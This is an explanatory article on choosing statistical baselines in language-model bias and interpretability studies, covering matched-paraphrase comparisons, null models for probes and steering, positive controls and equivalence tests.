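Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, leaving out questions where gender is clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she", and counted how often a model's answer changed. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. The standard error is √(0.149 × 0.851 / 919), or about 1.2 percentage points, which puts the rate about 13 standard errors above zero.

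They then reworded one sentence in each original question without changing its meaning, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The net effect of swapping gender is therefore 0.8 points. If the two rates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.17² + 1.15²), or about 1.6 points, which is twice the difference itself. The comparison with rewording therefore shows no clear effect of gender, while the comparison with zero shows only that the model's answers are unstable.

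A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording (p = 0.038), a gap of about 13 questions out of 919. The researchers ran four tests, two measures on each of two models, and neither of the larger model's p-values would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all four. The results also don't show that the larger model is more sensitive to gender than the smaller one, because that would require an interaction test.

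### Every edit is a compound treatment

Changing "he" to "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also replaces tokens and may change how the model processes the rest of the sentence. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with other changes. A prompt can also indicate that a patient is a woman in many ways, such as with a pronoun, a name or the word "female". Each may affect the answer differently, in which case "the effect of gender" has no single value.

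Yang and colleagues describe three possible responses. Researchers can define the edit more narrowly, show that many versions of it have the same effect, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, testing whether the average effect of the targeted edits exceeds that of harmless ones.

The same problem affects activations. Suppose researchers use pairs of template sentences, such as "The young man was late" and "The old man was late", to study how a model represents age. The template removes variation that ordinary text would have, which makes the two groups of activations look further apart. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested this by paraphrasing such pairs. The measured separation fell from 18.8 to 7.6 between age groups in GPT-2 Small, and from 8.3 to 2.8 between genders in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes still distinguished the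 groups almost perfectly, so the difference was smaller but still present.

### How to match a paraphrase

Editing more of a prompt usually changes more of a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers to one question, and it changed 14% when they reworded 60% of the tokens. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the model look unbiased even if it was biased.

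For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed. They then had another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original prompt until the share of tokens changed was within 0.5 percentage points of that target. In one case, swapping the patient's gender changed one token out of 58, and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". If none of 50 attempts came that close, they used the closest paraphrase that did not exceed the target.

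They then compared the two edits prompt by prompt:

difference = (change after the targeted edit) − (change after the paraphrase)

The test checks whether the average difference is greater than zero. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, as it does when comparing two layers on the same prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, treating the two flip rates as independent would give a p-value of about 0.12 instead of 0.038.

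Flip rates, like counts of "yes" in injection experiments, miss changes too small to alter the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The related Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit.

### Which published findings survived

The MedPerturb paper introduced a dataset of patient descriptions and reported that edits to gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues re-tested this claim on 100 descriptions with three yes-or-no questions each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. For each question, they compared four edits against matched paraphrases, using five measures on two Llama models. Five of the 120 tests were significant.

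Five of the 120 tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, which lowered the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.004. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results at the corrected cut-off, compared with about six at 0.05, so five is well above the expected number. However, the five results overlap. All of them concern the smaller model's response to "colorful" language (added exclamations and words such as "really"), and four measure the same two shifts in two similar ways. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on either model.

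The evidence on pain treatment is less clear. An earlier study used 50 patient descriptions and found that GPT-2 Large was more likely to refuse pain medication to some racial groups, particularly Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study and found that five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. They conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be the model's general sensitivity to wording.

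But the effect of race could still be larger than the effect of paraphrasing even though both are significant, so the two need to be compared directly. Yang and colleagues did this for Black and white men and for Asian and white men, in GPT-2 Large and two newer models. No model showed significant bias against the non-white group once the baseline was a matched paraphrase. However, neither pair was among the five that had differed significantly, so those five still need a direct test.

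A gender bias in judgements about occupation did remain when paraphrasing was the baseline. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B classified the people in 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses, and the researchers measured the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered this difference by about 0.5 relative to paraphrasing it, a change that multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The p-value was far below 10⁻²⁰.

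This bias barely changed the models' answers. In Qwen3-32B, swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The logit differences had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely reversed an answer. With this many biographies, the excess of flipped answers was still statistically significant, but it did not show the direction of the bias. The average change in the logit difference did, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average and leave the consistent bias.

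### Baselines for activations

Researchers can choose matched baselines for activations in the same way, by asking what else their procedure changes or has access to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that are easy to build and points out that they suit different questions. The table includes these and other baselines from studies of activations.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Explanation it leaves open |
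|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the procedure score this well if the labels were unrelated to the texts? | The real labels match differences in wording or length |
| Random weights | Did training improve the score? | Training added only simple word associations |
| Random embeddings, new each time a token appears | Does the result depend on consistent information about words? | The embeddings hold the information and the layers add nothing |
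| Rotated activations | Does the result depend on the specific directions the model uses? | Those directions represent something other than the claimed concept |
| Partly trained checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When in training does the effect appear? | Something else the model learned at the same time causes it |
| Random directions of the same length | Does it matter which direction researchers add? | Any direction in which real activations vary would have the same effect |
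| Unrelated questions | Does the intervention affect only the question of interest? | The intervention biases answers to all similar questions |
| Text-only method | Do the activations help someone answer the question? | The text-only method may do well whether or not the model uses the information |

The right baseline depends on the claim. For example, researchers should compare a steering vector for honesty with random directions rather than with a random network, which would reveal little about the vector.

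A baseline is informative only if it could change the score. Applying the same random rotation to all activations preserves the distances and angles between them. If researchers refit a linear probe after the rotation, its score will hardly change, because the probe's weights can rotate in the same way. An equal score is therefore not evidence against the original result.

In other cases, an unchanged score reveals a flaw in the measure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines claims that a particular linear map translates one model's activations into another's. A common similarity score, linear CKA, compares the two sets of activations without using the map. Randomly rotating the map therefore destroys the translation but leaves the score unchanged. A test based on this score and reconstruction accuracy accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong maps between Pythia models.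 A second test changed an activation in one model, translated the change with the map, and compared the effects on both models' outputs. Together, the two tests rejected all the wrong maps and accepted the correct one in all four settings.

### Four failure modes, and which ones a baseline cures

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail.

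| Failure mode | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A result is the best of 40 settings, or changes with the random seed | Corrections, confidence intervals and new data |
| Misspecification | Even the best small circuit reproduces the model's behaviour poorly | Reporting the remaining error, or trying another kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit the model equally well | More varied interventions, and reporting every explanation that fits |
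| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and researchers report that the model computes it | A baseline for the specific claim |

Baselines help most when the measurement doesn't match the claim, such as when a probe scores as well on a random network as on the trained one. They also reveal some estimation errors if researchers repeat the whole search on the baseline.

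Baselines help much less with the other two problems. A poor explanation can beat an even poorer baseline, so the paper recommends reporting how much the explanation gets wrong. A baseline also gives no basis for choosing between the two single-component circuits in the paper's example, which fit equally well.

A result can beat its baselines and still leave much uncertain. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained SAEs on two Pythia models and matched each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active. This naming method rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. The researchers then removed the contribution of each of the most strongly matched features. For 45% of them, this harmed prediction of the matched token significantly more than prediction of other tokens, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control features. The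 names therefore contain real information, but more than half of those tested lack support from the intervention.

### Baselines that are too weak

A baseline is too weak if it differs from the test condition in more than the claimed factor. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler baseline that added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the medical questions. This changed far fewer tokens than the style edits did. The table shows how many more answers each edit flipped than each baseline did when the question was whether patients could manage at home.

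| Edit | Model | Compared with the fixed sentence | Compared with a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | Llama-3.1-8B | +2 points | 0 points |
| Gender swap | Llama-3.1-70B | +1 point | 0 points |
| Uncertain language | Llama-3.1-8B | +12 points | 0 points |
| Uncertain language | Llama-3.1-70B | +8 points | 0 points |
| Colorful language | Llama-3.1-8B | +26 points | +17 points |
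| Colorful language | Llama-3.1-70B | +10 points | +2 points |

The effect of uncertain language disappears when the baseline changes about as much text as the edit does. For some of the longest edits, the matched paraphrases still changed less text than the edit, so the 17-point effect of colorful language may be slightly too high.

Running the same prompt repeatedly is also a weak baseline, because it measures only how much answers vary when the model picks words partly at random. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of the edit exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

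A weak baseline can be harder to spot when the edits are to activations. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong answer, asked them to explain their choice, and tested whether the explanation depended on the model's representation of the hint. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations tracked the hint with an R² of 0.95, and editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction matched to how activations vary. Eftekharizadeh then refitted the direction with the hint labels shuffled, and editing along this new direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. With only the random direction as a baseline, the effect would have looked much more specific to the hint than it was.

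Researchers also need to measure the actual size of their edits. Eftekharizadeh found that scaling two directions to the same length did not guarantee changes of equal size. In one model, a direction for the hint outperformed its control, but the two edits differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the hint's effect.

The control also has to go through every step of the analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that a control that skips the selection of results will give too low an estimate of the number of false positives.

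### Baselines that are too strong

A baseline can also contain part of the effect researchers are looking for. Rewording a patient's description can make the patient seem less reliable or the symptoms more serious, which might justify a different diagnosis. Such paraphrases inflate the baseline's flip rate and make a real effect of gender harder to detect. Similarly, comparing a steering vector for anger with one for irritation would subtract much of what the two emotions share.

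A comparison with matched paraphrases can miss a consistent bias if it measures only the size of the changes. Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people who differ only in age, race or gender. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in Llama-3.1-70B. None of the 14 contrasts between groups was significant when compared with matched paraphrases, but these tests ignored the direction of the changes. If paraphrases move half the decisions up by one unit and half down by one unit, the average size of the change is one, the same as if race had moved every decision up by one unit. The result is therefore weak evidence against a consistent bias. Yang and colleagues used a directional test on the occupation data but considered it less suited to the design of DiscrimEval.

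Some studies require more than a positive net effect. *Prune to Probe* (2026) temporarily switches off selected neurons and, for comparison, matched random ones. If switching off the random neurons has a substantial effect, it excludes the case, even when the selected neurons have a much larger effect. This avoids basing an explanation on a state that almost any disturbance would change, but it also excludes cases in which a specific effect occurs alongside a general one.

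### Why "not distinguishable" does not mean "absent"

The comparison on MedQA found no significant effect of gender in the smaller model, but it could easily have missed a small one. If we treat the two flip rates as independent, a real gap of 2 percentage points would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one several times the observed 0.8 points. Pairing the questions would narrow this range somewhat.

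Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points in either direction, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. They conclude that the difference is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. For MedQA, the interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.5, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. If only differences of 5 points or more mattered, the same data would establish equivalence. With a limit of 2 points and no real difference, researchers would need about 5,300 questions to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

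Hahami and colleagues measured a net effect of −0.01 ± 0.03 logits for injected concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. This is much stronger evidence of a negligible effect, because the range is so narrow.

Even a measured effect of exactly zero may not show equivalence. Eftekharizadeh points out that if a model always chooses the most probable token, its text stays the same until an intervention is strong enough to change one of those choices. The probabilities may shift considerably before that happens.

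More sensitive measures can help detect a difference between types of edit. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between gender swaps and paraphrases in how often Qwen3-8B changed its answer (p = 0.093). When they used Jensen-Shannon divergence on the same biographies, the difference was significant (p ≈ 0.00002).

### Positive controls

A positive control is a condition in which researchers already know that an effect exists. If the test doesn't detect that effect, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that no effect exists. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for drugs that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. One group of bacteria received an antibiotic known to prevent the film completely, and another received nothing. The untreated group showed that a film would form, and the antibiotic group showed that the experiment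 could detect a drug that worked.

Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?" as a positive control for their gender edits. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 96% in Llama-3.1-70B, far more than paraphrasing did. They made patients one year older as a negative control, since this should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, only one of five measures was significant (p = 0.046).

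An effect this large shows that the procedure works, but not that it could detect a gap of 2 points. Researchers also need positive controls with effects of realistic size. Yang and colleagues simulated shifts of different sizes and recorded how often each measure detected them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence often detected moderate shifts that flip rates missed.

Researchers can test a method for identifying mechanisms on a network they built to have a known mechanism. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) suggests using networks compiled from a written program, or tasks in which researchers can calculate the correct internal estimate exactly. If the method cannot recover a known mechanism, there is little reason to trust its null result on a language model. Recovering the mechanism would be weaker evidence that the method works on language models, because a built network may be much simpler than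 a trained one.

A positive control can also show that an effect is implausibly large. Hunter and colleagues discuss a proposed check on experiments about violent video games, in which people complete word stems such as "KI__" and researchers count the aggressive words. For the positive control, researchers tell people who haven't played a game to write as many aggressive words as they can. If playing a game appears to have an even larger effect, something is probably wrong. Replacing the entire prompt serves a similar purpose in patching experiments, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found trained directions whose effects were several times as large as the effect of replacing the prompt.

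### Objections to routine baselines

Better methods can reduce false positives, but researchers still need these comparisons to find out whether a new method is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements, such as limiting a probe's capacity to memorise, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. A baseline that many studies share makes it easier to judge whether a new method is an improvement.

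Others judge an explanation only by whether it helps with a practical task, which is reasonable if the claim is also practical. A company that wants its model to give fewer harmful answers may not care why a steering vector works, but it still needs to compare the vector with prompting or another available method. *Mechanistic Tomography* adds that a usefulness benchmark can produce false positives, like any other test. Usefulness also doesn't establish a mechanism. The paper's example is a direction related to a model's uncertainty, which may steer the model's output without representing what it believes.

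Exploratory work has a better case for an exemption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes it from its recommendations because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, not test them. Requiring 20 random networks before anyone may describe an odd feature would slow the search for ideas. The exemption is no longer reasonable once researchers present the feature as an established result. To separate exploration from testing, Eftekharizadeh used one part of the data to revise the methods and another to choose the remaining settings, then fixed the analysis and ran it once on a third part. Quick controls are still often worth running during exploration, since they can spare researchers weeks of work on an artefact.

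Researchers could also choose whichever baseline makes their result look best. No general rule prevents this, because the right baseline depends on the claim. If researchers choose the baseline in advance and report their reasons, readers can at least dispute the choice.

### A short reporting procedure and its cost

The following steps combine the recommendations in these studies.

1. State the claim and the most plausible alternative explanation. Choose a baseline in which the alternative could produce the effect but the claimed factor could not.
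2. Before seeing the test results, fix the measure, the number of tests and the smallest effect that would matter.
3. Choose the layer, strength and other settings on separate data, or repeat the full search for the baseline.
4. Measure how well the conditions match, for example in tokens changed or in the size of the edits to activations.
5. Run a positive control with an effect of realistic size.
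6. Report the original effect, the baseline and the net effect with a confidence interval, along with the alternatives that remain.

Most of this work takes little compute compared with training a language model. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffling labels, rotating activations or randomising a single block needs no retraining of the model and often takes one forward pass or less per input. Researchers can reuse saved activations to calculate confidence intervals, and 20 random networks are enough for a test at the 0.05 level. Comparing an SAE with SAEs from 20 random networks takes much more compute, because it requires training 20 more SAEs. Partly trained checkpoints are available only if the developer saved and shared them.

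Searching over many settings can also take a lot of compute. Suppose researchers test an honesty vector and 99 random vectors at 40 combinations of layer and strength, with 100 prompts each. That takes 400,000 runs, compared with 4,000 for the honesty vector alone. They could instead use 50 of the prompts to choose the best setting for the honesty vector, then compare all 100 vectors at that setting on the other 50, which takes 7,000 runs. This tests whether the honesty vector beats random ones at the chosen setting, but not whether a random vector would do as well at a different setting.
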